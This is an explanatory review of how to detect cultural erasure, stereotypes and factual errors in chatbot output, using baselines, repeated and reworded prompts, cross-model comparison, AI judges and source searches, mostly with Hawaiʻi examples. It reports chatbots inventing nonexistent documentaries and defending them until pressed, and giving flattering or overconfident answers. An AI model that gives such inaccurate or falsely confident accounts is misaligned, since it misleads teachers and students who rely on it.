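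Researchers can also build a baseline by asking people what matters to them. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers from nine countries about which artefacts, practices or other attributes people considered most important in their culture. A language model sorted the answers into 11 categories. Cuisine made up 14.3 per cent of the labels for France but only 1.4 per cent for India. By this baseline, a description that dwelt on food would be skewed for India but much more fitting for France.

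The researchers then collected 425 responses from each of three models describing each country's culture, and compared the categories with the survey. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match tended to be worse for countries culturally further from the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant trend. The three models also made nearly the same errors, with correlations above 0.97.

That similarity may partly come from the way the researchers counted. People gave short survey answers naming a few things, whereas a model's long answer could touch on every category. If a model always mentioned all 11 categories, each would make up about 9 per cent of its total. The model would then appear to neglect architecture and physical spaces in every country, because these made up 45 per cent of the survey labels on average. So even a carefully built baseline can produce an apparent skew if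 the human and model answers differ in form.

### Which places a model describes and recommends

*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure cultural erasure across the world. It reports one study of omission, where a culture does not appear at all, and another of simplification, where a culture appears in a one-dimensional form.

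One study had Google's PaLM describe 50 cities. For each city, it collected ten responses to each of five prompts, for 2,500 descriptions in total. Three people read each description and marked its themes, such as culture, economy, history and social issues. A theme counted as present if at least two of them marked it.

Eight of the ten cities with the most cultural descriptions were in the West, and the other two were in Asia or Africa. Nine of the ten with the fewest were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities that scored highest for economic themes (business, growth and poverty) were also in Africa or Asia. African cities had economic themes more often than cities on any other continent, and cultural themes less often than cities in Europe, North America or Latin America. Qadri and colleagues link this to a history of Western writing that treats the global North as civilised and the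 South as in need of development.

The comparison is between continents. Within the African descriptions, culture was slightly more common than economy, at 21.4 per cent against 20.0 per cent. But 21.4 per cent is still very low, because one of the five prompts asked for a few paragraphs about the city's culture. If every answer to that prompt had covered culture, those answers alone would have brought the figure to 20 per cent.

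Eleven professional annotators recruited in India marked the themes in December 2022. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may not have known enough to judge descriptions of so many places. An annotator might, for instance, recognise a famous European museum as culture more readily than a ceremony in Kinshasa, which would exaggerate the gap.

To test for omission, Qadri and colleagues gave PaLM 2 seven travel requests, such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" They put each request to four kinds of application, including a general chatbot and an educational tutor, and collected ten answers each time, for a total of 280. An answer could recommend more than one city.

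| Region | Share of answers naming a city there | City named most often |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | Rome |
| Western Europe | 41.1% | Paris |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7% | Tokyo |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% | London |
| North America | 21.8% | New York |
| Southern Asia | 8.9% | Varanasi |
| Northern Africa | 2.9% | Marrakech |
| Polynesia | 0% | None |
| Western Africa | 0% | None |

Eight of the 22 regions never appeared: Polynesia, Melanesia, Micronesia, the Caribbean, Central Asia, and Western, Central and Eastern Africa. Those that did appear were often represented by only one or two places. London was the only city named in Northern Europe, and Paris accounted for 94 per cent of the references to Western Europe. Southern Asia appeared often only when the user wanted a spiritual journey.

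How remarkable a zero is depends on the baseline. Western Africa has hundreds of millions of people and some very large cities. Polynesia, without Hawaiʻi and New Zealand, has fewer than a million people and hardly any cities, and the prompts asked for a city. If the baseline is population, Western Africa's absence is remarkable and Polynesia's is expected, but if every region should appear equally often, both are remarkable. Honolulu is Polynesian by culture and American by government, so it could count toward either region.

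Liu and colleagues make the related criticism that Qadri and colleagues never spell out a better alternative. Liu and colleagues infer from the measurements that descriptions of the global South should contain as much about culture as descriptions of the North. For travel, they infer that each region should appear more often than some minimum, or that countries from the South and North should be mixed throughout the ranking. A model could meet one of these goals while failing another. For instance, it could add a paragraph on crafts to every description of Lagos and still never recommend visiting the city.

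The criticism doesn't invalidate the findings. It is hard to think of a sensible baseline under which a chatbot should never mention a city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa to people who like art, history or museums. But without a baseline, it is difficult to decide how large the fault is, or when a developer has fixed it.

PaLM and PaLM 2 are several generations old, and there seems to be no direct repeat of either study on newer models. The more recent evidence covers related tasks:

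- *Where Should I Study?* (2025) examined university recommendations from three open models. The one with the widest coverage, Llama 3.1 8B, recommended universities in 48 per cent of countries, and Gemma did so in only 17.4 per cent. India scored zero for representation with all three, despite its huge higher education system.
- *Web search in Latin America* (2026) summarises research in which models' travel recommendations favoured places that were already popular and gave less detail about poorer countries.
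- McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot in a small exploratory study. In the resulting stories, Black characters faced hardship while white characters moved through the world with more control over their lives.

These results are consistent with those of Qadri and colleagues, but they can't show whether the gap for any particular culture has grown or shrunk. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models' faults arise in training, lists as an open question which cultures are most prone to erasure.

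### When one output is enough

A single answer recommending Paris to someone who likes art is not evidence of erasure, because the absence of Western Africa is visible only across the whole set of 280 answers. A reviewer can show from the Cook answer alone that it downplays something, because histories and teaching materials document both the missing facts and the harmful pattern.

Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure and found that researchers often look for patterns across many outputs. They suggest that some do so because they have not specified the background conditions in advance and hope to discover them in the data. They encourage researchers to consider cases where a single output would be enough. This advice is useful to a teacher, who usually has only one worksheet to judge. However, one worksheet cannot show that ChatGPT routinely sanitises Cook. Somebody would have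 to ask it repeatedly and in different words to establish that.

A baseline and a large sample can also be used together. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) tested what happens to cultural markers when language models rework text in different varieties of English. The baseline is the original text, so a reader can compare it with a single output and see that a respectful form of address has gone. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed 10.26 per cent of the markers on average. The large sample also showed that the models erased politeness conventions, forms of respect and words expressing relationships 1.9 times as much as ordinary vocabulary.

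Some of those deletions may not be faults. A writer who wants a brisk business email may be glad to lose an elaborate greeting. The deletion matters more if the writer wanted only the grammar corrected, or if teachers and employers already treat that variety of English as inferior. Asking the models to preserve cultural markers cut the losses by 29 per cent, so a user who cares about these markers can ask for them to be kept but would still need to check the output.

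### When an exact request fails

When a chatbot leaves something out of a general answer, asking for it directly is a quick way to learn more about the omission. If the missing material appears, the chatbot has it but does not use it by default. If it still doesn't appear, the fault is more serious, because the user cannot correct it by writing a better prompt.

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, found both situations with image generators. They held online workshops with 34 people from many countries, most of them experts in fields such as AI or cultural studies. A request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. Participants got a breakfast from northeast India only after several rounds of more specific prompts.

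Some participants could not get their culture depicted at all. One man from Myanmar wanted pictures related to the culture of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority there. He said he gave "a very straight prompt with the true description" and tried almost every AI platform, but the faces and other details were very different from what he asked for. This is one person's account, and image generators have changed since early 2025, but an ambiguous request seems an unlikely explanation for the results he described.

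Kiden and colleagues later evaluated 312 images from eight countries more systematically. Ugandan evaluators found that the pictures of their country showed only rural areas and poorer people, even when the prompt specified Kampala, the capital. A village is a reasonable response to "Uganda", so rural pictures are stronger evidence of skew when the prompt names Kampala.

Participants suggested that a system without enough information about a culture should tell the user so instead of inventing something. They also said that some small communities may not want developers to use their information. For such a community, openly declining to produce a picture could be better than producing even an accurate one.

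The evaluation also included a step that would help with text. Before generating any images, the evaluators wrote down what a picture should and should not include, then compared at least three images for each prompt with their notes. A teacher could do the same by listing three or four things that an account of Cook's visit must mention before asking for one. The list gives the teacher something to compare the account with, written before a fluent answer can make its own selection of facts seem natural. However, the list can include only things the teacher already knows about.

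### Showing which perspectives are missing

Teachers in two of the Hawaiʻi workshops wanted software to help with that problem and proposed a small display showing how perspectives were distributed in an output. One wanted to see at a glance that an answer was "well-rounded". Another, thinking of a generated biography, wanted to know "what perspectives are missing".

Zhao and colleagues sketch how such a display could work. One program would identify the main issues in a text, and another would work out the text's position on each. The display would then compare these positions with a collection of known perspectives. For an account of the American takeover of Hawaiʻi, it might show that most of the text follows the US government's view and none of it follows the queen's.

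The first objection is that nobody can list every view that a text leaves out. The display can only show gaps relative to its collection, so it would not flag a perspective missing from both the output and the collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting users define a perspective and having the software check for it. This is feasible, but it assumes that users already know what should be there. It would help a teacher who knows about Queen Liliʻuokalani check a long text quickly, but would do little for one who has never heard of her. A display that marked an answer as well-rounded could even make the second teacher less careful.

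The other objection, raised by Zhao and colleagues, is that treating erased history as a mere difference in perspective can understate how serious the erasure is. Cook's attempt to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu happened, and a display that labelled it "Hawaiian perspective" would suggest that people elsewhere may reasonably believe it did not. One teacher complained about this kind of denial: "we know certain things happened but AI said it hadn't."

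Other questions call for several perspectives. Liu and colleagues discuss an example from Warmhold Mollema, who considers how ChatGPT answers "What gives life to the body?" Mollema expects the answers to draw on sources such as Western biology and Christianity, and never on the concepts that the Akan of West Africa use to explain a person's life and spirit. He does not think a chatbot should give the Akan answer by default. It is hard, though, to describe a better answer that includes the Akan view without listing every tradition in the world.

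A reviewer can therefore separate missing events from missing interpretations before using a display. If the output omits an event that the evidence supports, the remedy is to state it. If it omits an interpretation, the remedy is to add it and say who holds it. The attribution needs to be fairly precise, because "the Hawaiian perspective" can hide disagreements among Hawaiians. Teachers in the immersion programme pointed out that even Hawaiian-language newspapers took different positions depending on who ran them, and one teacher recalled reading in Hawaiian that "surfing is bad".

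## Comparing outputs and using AI judges

A teacher who has never heard of Queen Liliʻuokalani can still ask the chatbot more questions and compare its answers, since this requires no knowledge of the culture. The comparison can show that an answer is unstable, generic or inconsistent with something else the chatbot wrote, but it can't show that an answer is right.

### Asking the same chatbot again

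The simplest comparison is to ask the same question again in a new conversation. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the wording will change, and the reviewer should compare the details instead. Suppose a teacher asks three times what an ʻohe kāpala is, and the chatbot says a bamboo stamp twice and a wooden drum once. At least one of those answers must be wrong, so the teacher should look the word up. Three different stories about Pele would be less alarming, since moʻolelo have several legitimate versions. But a chatbot that produces a new version every time may be making them up.

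If all three answers agree, the teacher learns only that the chatbot gives this answer consistently. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate computing course put hard multiple-choice science questions to OpenAI models, 50 times per question. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the agreed answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. Its most common answer was wrong 52 per cent of the time overall, so strong agreement barely improved the odds. Agreement was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, as the error rate fell from 42 per cent overall to 28 per cent when agreement was high. These models date from 2025, and the rates for a current chatbot writing about Hawaiʻi would be different. But any model that has learned a mistake from its training text can repeat it every time.

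Repetition across outputs is more informative when the suspected fault is a stereotype, because the repetition is itself the fault. For example, eight out of ten puzzles set in Honolulu might involve pineapples.

Rewording the question tests whether an answer depends on the phrasing. If the drum appears after "What is an ʻohe kāpala?" but not after "How do people use an ʻohe kāpala?", the teacher should distrust it. Often, though, rewording changes little. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares models' responses to documents with those of human readers. Paraphrasing the prompt preserved 91 per cent of the models' agreement with themselves. In a later pilot on some of the documents, giving the models a different goal for reading preserved only 39 per cent. A reviewer may therefore learn more by changing the purpose of the request, for instance by asking for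 a museum label or a list of common mistakes about the object.

An answer that stays the same when the question is reworded can still be wrong. The people in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, yet on 28 per cent of the science questions GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for everybody who tried it. The new wording also shouldn't suggest an answer, because a question like "Isn't an ʻohe kāpala a kind of drum?" mostly tests whether the chatbot will agree with the user.

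### Swapping the culture

A reviewer can also change only the place in a request. For example, a teacher might ask for the pineapple puzzle again, first for children in Apia, Samoa, and then for children in Columbus, Ohio. If the Samoan children pick coconuts while the Ohio children count stickers, the chatbot is using tropical fruit to mark Pacific classrooms and treating the Ohio one as ordinary. If the original and both new puzzles have the same plot with different names, the local setting adds almost nothing.

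A difference between the versions shows that the place affects the output, but it may not reflect how the places really differ. Similar versions may be generic, or they may be accurate, since children in Honolulu and Columbus have a lot in common.

There is some evidence that models make cultures too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ in what they find acceptable. For many scenarios, their estimates also matched only weakly with which societies were more accepting, though they did better on some behaviours, especially kissing and flirting. So if a chatbot gives nearly the same answer to a question about manners for two distant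 countries, it may be missing a real difference, and if its answers differ, it may be wrong about which country is more accepting.

Swapping can also expose a default culture. *CulTrace* (2025) examined the internal processing of small models as they answered cultural questions. One Llama model tended to default to Japan, and one Gemma model to the United States, whatever culture the question was about. A detail that stays in every version of an output could come from such a default. The reviewer still has to work out which culture the detail belongs to, and can easily overlook a familiar default.

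### Asking in another language

A model may draw on different text when asked a question in Hawaiian than when asked it in English. If the two answers give different dates for an event, at least one is wrong, but the reviewer cannot assume that the answer in the local language is more reliable. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested models on national facts such as leaders' birth years, monuments and wars. Most models did better in Western languages on leaders and monuments. Models that were accurate about one country were not always accurate about another, even in the same language. However, Eriksson and colleagues found that prompts in local languages modestly improved models' estimates of social norms.

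A model can also make the same mistake in two languages. *FirmCORe* (2026) asked models questions about business partnerships in two languages. Each model gave the same wrong answer in both languages for between 21.5 and 38.8 per cent of the question pairs. The questions were not about culture, but the results show that asking in a second language is not an independent check.

This check suits a teacher in an immersion programme, who can read both answers. A reviewer who doesn't read Hawaiian would need a translation, and if the same chatbot supplies it, the translation may remove the difference the reviewer is looking for.

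### Asking a different model

The more often two chatbots make the same mistakes, the less their agreement confirms an answer, even if they come from different companies.

In an invented example, one model writes 1,000 details about various cultures, of which 700 are right and 300 wrong. A second model, asked about the same things, agrees with 80 per cent of the right details. The table shows what happens if it also agrees with 5 per cent or 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

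| | Agrees with 5% of wrong details | Agrees with 60% of wrong details |
|---|---|---|
| Right details the models agree on | 560 | 560 |
| Wrong details the models agree on | 15 | 180 |
| **Share of agreed details that are wrong** | **3%** | **24%** |
| Right details the models disagree on | 140 | 140 |
| Wrong details the models disagree on | 285 | 120 |
| **Share of disputed details that are wrong** | **67%** | **46%** |

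Agreement between the models cuts the chance that a detail is wrong from 30 per cent to about 3 per cent if they rarely share errors, but only to about 24 per cent if they often do. In the second case, the reviewer learns very little from agreement. Disagreement is a useful warning in both cases.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two large datasets. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in one dataset and 42 per cent in the other. Random choice would have given 33 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

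The 60 per cent measured there cannot be used directly in the table because it excludes questions that only one model got wrong. Suppose the second model gets 150 of the first model's 300 wrong details right and repeats 60 per cent of the other 150. The models then agree on 90 wrong details, which are about 14 per cent of all the details they agree on.

A multiple-choice question also has only a few wrong answers, while a description of a wedding can be wrong in thousands of ways. Models can still produce similar responses when they write freely. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Responses from different models were on average 71 to 82 per cent similar, on a scale computed from the meaning of the text.

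*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that those figures overstate the convergence. Any two responses to one prompt share a topic and a format, and between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the similarity threshold of 0.8. Nobody had collected human responses for comparison either. Some convergence remains, because pairs in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5 per cent of 750 responses from 15 newer models compared time to a river, though time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Different models clearly can favour the same answer, so if a second chatbot also has Malia picking pineapples, the teacher can't conclude that pineapples suit a class in Honolulu.

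Different models can even invent the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied references to software components that do not exist. For one kind of component, 55 per cent of the invented items came from more than one model, compared with 25 per cent of the other invented items.

There is less direct evidence about culture. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues compared three models with survey answers and found nearly identical errors, though the counting method probably exaggerated the similarity. In *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual quiz, every model erred most often by misidentifying practices, beliefs and symbols. This shows that the models were weak on the same kind of question, but not whether they gave the same wrong answers.

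Agreement between models is much better evidence in some subjects than in others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families were unanimous and wrong on only 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper treats four of the six as real errors, each caused by a convention or assumption that the models shared. In one, all four gave an energy per mole where the expected answer was per gram. A reviewer of cultural content needs to catch errors that come from shared conventions. If most writing about Hawaiʻi takes a visitor's point of view, several models trained on it can agree because their answers all reflect that point of view.

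### Asking directly about a detail

In one of the Indian stories Bhagat and colleagues collected, a grandfather talks about the Polo Ground, where a statue of Paona Brajabashi stands. A reader objected that the statue is at the Khongjom War Memorial. The researchers turned this objection into a question that makes sense without the story, asking where in Manipur the statue is.

They did the same with many of the faults readers had marked. GPT-4.1 drafted a question from each fault and the reader's comment, and 61 people who knew the languages or regions checked the drafts, correcting or discarding the bad ones. The question bank has 568 questions in English and 1,115 in Indian languages. Models answered about 77 per cent of the English questions correctly, and the six models answered about 60 per cent of the Indian-language questions correctly.

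The models scored much higher than one might expect, given that every question came from a fault in a generated story. To check whether this was because each model was answering questions about other models' mistakes, the researchers tested each one on questions from its own stories. The six still averaged about 76 per cent in English, so a model can put a statue in the wrong place in a story and give the right place when asked.

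A reviewer can use this by listing the names, foods, objects and customs in a text and asking the model about each in a new conversation. The question should not reveal the text's answer, so "Where is the statue?" is better than "Is the statue at the Polo Ground?" If the reply contradicts the text, at least one of them is probably wrong. The reply is often more likely to be right, but the reviewer should confirm it elsewhere. If the reply matches the text, the model may have made the same mistake twice.

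The check misses omissions, because there is nothing in the text to ask about. It also misses most clichés. For example, a chatbot asked whether people in southern India drink filter coffee can truthfully answer yes.

The 77 per cent figure probably also overstates how well the method works. About 43 per cent of the English questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so models could get some of them right by guessing. The question writers also had a local reader's comment identifying the suspect detail. Somebody who doesn't know the culture would have to choose which details to ask about without that help, or ask about all of them.

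Some of the questions may not have had one right answer. Two people independently reviewed a subset. They agreed 85.2 per cent of the time on whether a question was valid and 82.2 per cent on whether the expected answer was correct, but only 68.5 per cent on whether there was a single answer. One question asks which of three Odia dishes people do not typically serve at wedding feasts. Families could reasonably differ on that, so a chatbot that contradicts its own story about it may have given two acceptable answers.

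Newer models may contradict themselves less, at least on short questions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on two facts separately and then on a question that required both. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got both facts right, each failed the combined question only about 2.6 per cent of the time. A model has many more chances to make a mistake in a long story, because it has to choose dozens of details that the prompt doesn't specifically ask for.

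Asking the chatbot how sure it is helps less. The same paper found that stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones across model families. In *FirmCORe*, one Qwen model marked 90 per cent of its Chinese answers as high-confidence, but 32 per cent of those were wrong.

### AI judges in five African communities

An AI judge, a language model asked to score another model's output, could read thousands of outputs in the time a teacher needs for a few. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, August 2026), the African study mentioned earlier for its taxonomy, tested whether an AI judge's scores match those of people from the communities described.

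The researchers had seven models write 199 stories about everyday life with type 2 diabetes. Each story had four short paragraphs, and an image generator illustrated every paragraph. The characters were Hausa from northern Nigeria, Kikuyu or Luo from Kenya, AmaXhosa from South Africa, or Xichangana from Mozambique. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese, and the rest were in English.

Nineteen culture representatives, between two and six per community, practised on 20 stories. They then scored about 40 stories set in their own community on a scale from 0 (no cultural relevance) to 100 (a very strong fit). Five AI judges (GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5) scored the same stories on the same scale. The researchers ran each judge three times and averaged its scores.

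A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that a judge's scores rose and fell exactly in step with the representatives' average, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The last column shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the representatives'.

| Community | Correlation, lowest to highest judge | Judge's average minus representatives' average |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 points |
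| Hausa | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 points |
| Kikuyu | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 points |
| Xichangana | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 points |
| AmaXhosa | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 points |

The judges put the Luo and Hausa stories in roughly the same order as the representatives did, and their averages were close as well.

An AI judge can match people's average score while disagreeing with them about which outputs are better. GPT-5.5 gave the AmaXhosa stories the same average score as the representatives did, but the correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.28. This result is uncertain because only two people scored those stories.

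Little can be learned from the correlation for Xichangana, because the representatives gave nearly every story a low score (24.5 on average) and disagreed about the finer differences. The gap of roughly 35 to 45 points between their average and the judges' averages is much stronger evidence that the judges rated the stories differently. On the shared scale, the representatives' average meant that cultural details were present but weakly integrated, while the judges' averages, in the 60s, meant that most details were meaningful and suited the community.

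Part of the reason may be the language. One representative complained that the stories overused a verb form typical of Brazilian Portuguese, which a judge that accepts any fluent Portuguese would miss. Another objected to a hat worn at a hospital consultation, which people there consider disrespectful. A judge that doesn't know this custom would miss the problem. The study did not test this explanation.

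All five judges overrated the Xichangana stories, so a panel of them would have agreed on a badly wrong result. Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen. When they used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge counted any mistake the two models shared as correct, and so overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. Company ties can't fully explain the overrating in the African study, because Kimi, the only judge from a model family that hadn't written any of the stories, still overrated the Xichangana ones by 38 points.

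Adding judges can make a result look more reliable without making it more accurate. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties from mathematics tutoring conversations. The models agreed with each other (kappa 0.755 to 0.781) more than they agreed with the human reference (kappa 0.524 to 0.597).

### Calibration and newer judges

The judges in *Toward Cultural Alignment* received no examples of stories that community members had already scored. The researchers recommend calibrating judges separately for each community, but they did not test a calibrated judge. The simplest calibration would be to have people score a sample of stories, find how much higher the judge's scores are on average, and subtract that amount from all the judge's scores. That would remove most of the 40-point error for Xichangana. It would not help with AmaXhosa, because subtracting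 the same number from every score leaves the order unchanged.

Better instructions have helped AI judges a little. *JuICE*, the four-country study of chatbot answers, gave one judge, Gemma 4 31B, definitions and examples of each kind of fault. The judge then found 39 per cent of the confirmed faults, up from 34 per cent, but 52 per cent of its flags matched a confirmed fault, down from 60 per cent. When all the examples showed easily verified errors, the judge got worse at finding four of the five more interpretive kinds of cultural fault.

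Newer and larger models have not solved the problem either. *JuICE* tested judges including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none found more than 48 per cent of the faults that people had spotted. The judges were weakest on missing context, where the six best found only 19 to 31 per cent of the confirmed faults. Gemini 3 Flash found the most human-spotted faults, although it is smaller and slightly older than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the African study, the larger Qwen model tracked the representatives better than the smaller one for Hausa, Kikuyu and Xichangana, but worse for AmaXhosa. Later models may do better, but they would have to be compared with people's judgements again to confirm it.

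*JuICE* also provides the best argument for using AI judges. Two of them, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, reviewed the same answers as the native speakers, and people then checked everything that either model had flagged. The final list has about 7.1 faults per answer, but people had found only 2.26 per answer themselves. Most of the list therefore came from the AI judges, and both native speakers accepted each of those faults even though they had missed it at first. People may accept a suggested fault more readily than they would raise it, and the faults the judges found tended to be plain errors of fact and language. Even so, a person who knows the culture can catch more faults with a judge's list of suspicious passages than by reading alone.

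### Choosing what a knowledgeable person should see first

None of these checks is enough to approve an output, but they can help a school decide how to use the limited time of someone who knows the culture. In the invented example where the two models often share errors, they disagree on 260 details, and 120 of those are wrong. If that person checked 260 details at random, about 78 would be wrong. Checking the disagreements first would therefore find about 50% more errors for the same work.

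It also leaves 180 wrong details among those the models agree on. The expert should therefore also see a random sample of the agreed details. Otherwise nobody will find the mistakes the models share, which are likely to include the stereotypes most common in the training text.

The whole outputs to send for review first are those in which the chatbot contradicts itself, changes a fact when the question changes, or writes something that would fit any other place. An AI judge's scores can help order the rest, but a fixed pass mark is risky. With a pass mark of 50, a typical Xichangana story would have passed, though the representatives gave it about 25. Sending the lowest-scoring stories first would have worked well for Luo. A school in Hawaiʻi can't tell which case its own resembles until someone who knows the culture has scored a sample of the chatbot's outputs, including some that the judge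 rated highly.

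## Checking claims when few sources exist

A teacher who doubts a chatbot's claim and has nobody to ask will usually look for a source. That works well for the height of the Eiffel Tower, but for many claims about Hawaiian culture, there is no published source, or the teacher can't find it, read it or rely on it.

### Why a source may be missing

Some knowledge passes only from person to person. The educators in *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* described storytelling within the community as the main source of accurate local moʻolelo. One, who teaches at a rural school on Maui, prefers stories about the town itself because his pupils respond best to them. He learns them from his wife, who grew up there. If a chatbot got one of these stories wrong, he could check it with her, but a colleague searching online would probably find nothing.

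Other records exist but are not online. Some teachers in the Hawaiian immersion programme told Zhao and colleagues that they were afraid to put their own lessons online. Many languages also lack the basic tools for getting text online. According to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, mainstream devices, browsers and applications do not support over 6,000 of the world's more than 7,000 living languages.

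A source may also be in a language the reviewer can't read. Many teachers who have moved to Hawaii from the mainland, for example, can't read Hawaiian-language newspapers. Machine translation only partly solves this problem. One educator who worked with Hawaiian speakers found that AI translations, except for Gemini's, were not very accurate and needed revising by hand.

A community can restrict knowledge, as Kamehameha's lieutenants did with the location of his grave, or restrict who may perform a ceremony. In Australia, only an elder can deliver a Welcome to Country, in which traditional owners welcome visitors to their land. *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (Alterator, Maddox and colleagues, 2025) describes asking ChatGPT for one. ChatGPT praised the request, then gave guidance for a different practice, an Acknowledgement of Country, but called it a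 Welcome. Finding the wording of a real Welcome would not have solved the problem, because a teacher who is not an elder can't deliver it.

Finally, the only written accounts may come from outsiders. When Cook reached Hawaiʻi, he and his crew kept journals, but Hawaiian did not become a written language until the 1820s. Hawaiians later wrote their own histories, though a chatbot may still rely more on outsiders' books. One educator in Hawaiʻi believed, without having measured the training text, that many of the books scanned for AI "come from the mainland" and carry a colonial point of view.

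### What a failed search shows

A failed search is stronger evidence against a claim when searches usually find sources for true claims. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer thinks a chatbot's claim is as likely to be true as false. For a well-documented culture, a search finds a source for 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, compared with 15 and 5 per cent for a poorly documented culture. The table shows the search results for 100 true claims and 100 false ones.

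| | Well-documented culture | Poorly documented culture |
|---|---|---|
| True claims with a source | 90 | 15 |
| False claims with a source | 10 | 5 |
| True claims without a source | 10 | 85 |
| False claims without a source | 90 | 95 |
| **Chance that a claim without a source is true** | **10%** | **47%** |
| **Chance that a claim with a source is true** | **90%** | **75%** |

In the first column, 100 claims have no source and 10 of them are true. In the second, 180 claims have no source and 85 of them (about 47 per cent) are true. The reviewer started at 50 per cent, so failing to find a source barely changes their estimate in the second case. Finding a source is more informative, but only if few false claims have one.

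In an extreme case of confusing scarce sources with non-existence, an AI model described Fon as "a fictional language". *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* reports that millions of people in Benin and neighbouring countries speak it.

The right column also depends on the kind of claim. When Alterator and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a lesson plan about Indigenous Australians in the Second World War, it listed documentaries that did not exist. A real documentary normally leaves listings, reviews and catalogue entries, so failing to find any is strong evidence that the documentary does not exist, even when few people have written about its subject. A family story from a small town on Maui leaves no such records, so failing to find it is much weaker evidence that it is false.

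Before searching, the reviewer should work out where a true claim of this kind would have left a trace, and look there. The chatbot is a poor guide to where to look. When the researchers questioned the documentaries, ChatGPT generated detailed strategies for finding them, and only persistent questioning produced a response that they didn't exist. If a sensible search fails and people may never have written the claim down, the accurate worksheet entry is "no source found", followed by the places searched, not "false".

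### When a source exists but proves little

A source shows that somebody made a claim, but it may be only weak evidence that the claim is true or that a community accepts it. For example, the Hawaiian-language newspaper that condemned surfing is weak evidence that Hawaiians disapproved of it, because such papers disagreed with one another.

Teachers in the same workshop also mentioned a publication in Hawaiian that called ʻohana, the word for family, "a made up word". Zhao and colleagues give no title or date, so it is unclear whether the writer was attacking the culture or making a narrower point about the word's history. Either way, a chatbot could cite the publication accurately and still mislead, because a teacher who can't read Hawaiian might assume that anything written in it comes from people who care about Hawaiian culture.

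### How AI text gets into the record

AI can produce the sources that people later use to check it. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for the most common verbs in an Indigenous language and sells the answer as a book. A teacher later asks a chatbot about one of those verbs, finds that the book agrees, and takes this as confirmation from a second source, even though both answers came from language models. A chatbot that searches the web might even cite the book.

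In *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* (2024), Antti Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, examined sample pages from a series of word books. Five of the first eight Plains Cree verbs were entirely wrong. The book translated "miyo", which means "good" or "well", as "do", and the noun "amisk", which means "beaver", as "time".

Arppe then asked ChatGPT for common Cree verbs and again got mostly gibberish, with an occasional correct word. Asking twice would have given a learner false confidence, because nine words appeared in both of ChatGPT's lists of ten, and seven of them had the same translation each time.

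Arppe suspected that the books were made with ChatGPT or a similar tool, but did not establish it. The samples also don't show the book and ChatGPT making the same error, which would make each seem to confirm the other. For example, the book translated "mîcisow" as "get", while ChatGPT gave "to eat", which is close to the real meaning. The samples do show that a learner could find the same sort of nonsense in a book and a chatbot, and that neither is a safe check on the other.

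Removing such books takes effort. Amazon took down a questionable Plains Cree book after journalists contacted the company (APTN News, *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*). AI-generated books have also entered Google Books, which many people search for reliable material (Maiberg, 2024, *Google Books Is Indexing AI-Generated Garbage*).

Wikipedia has a related problem in languages with few editors. In September 2025, a Wikimedia committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. According to the decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the language has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. Machine translators, and later other AI tools, had frequently produced nonsense, which the only active administrator had to find and delete.

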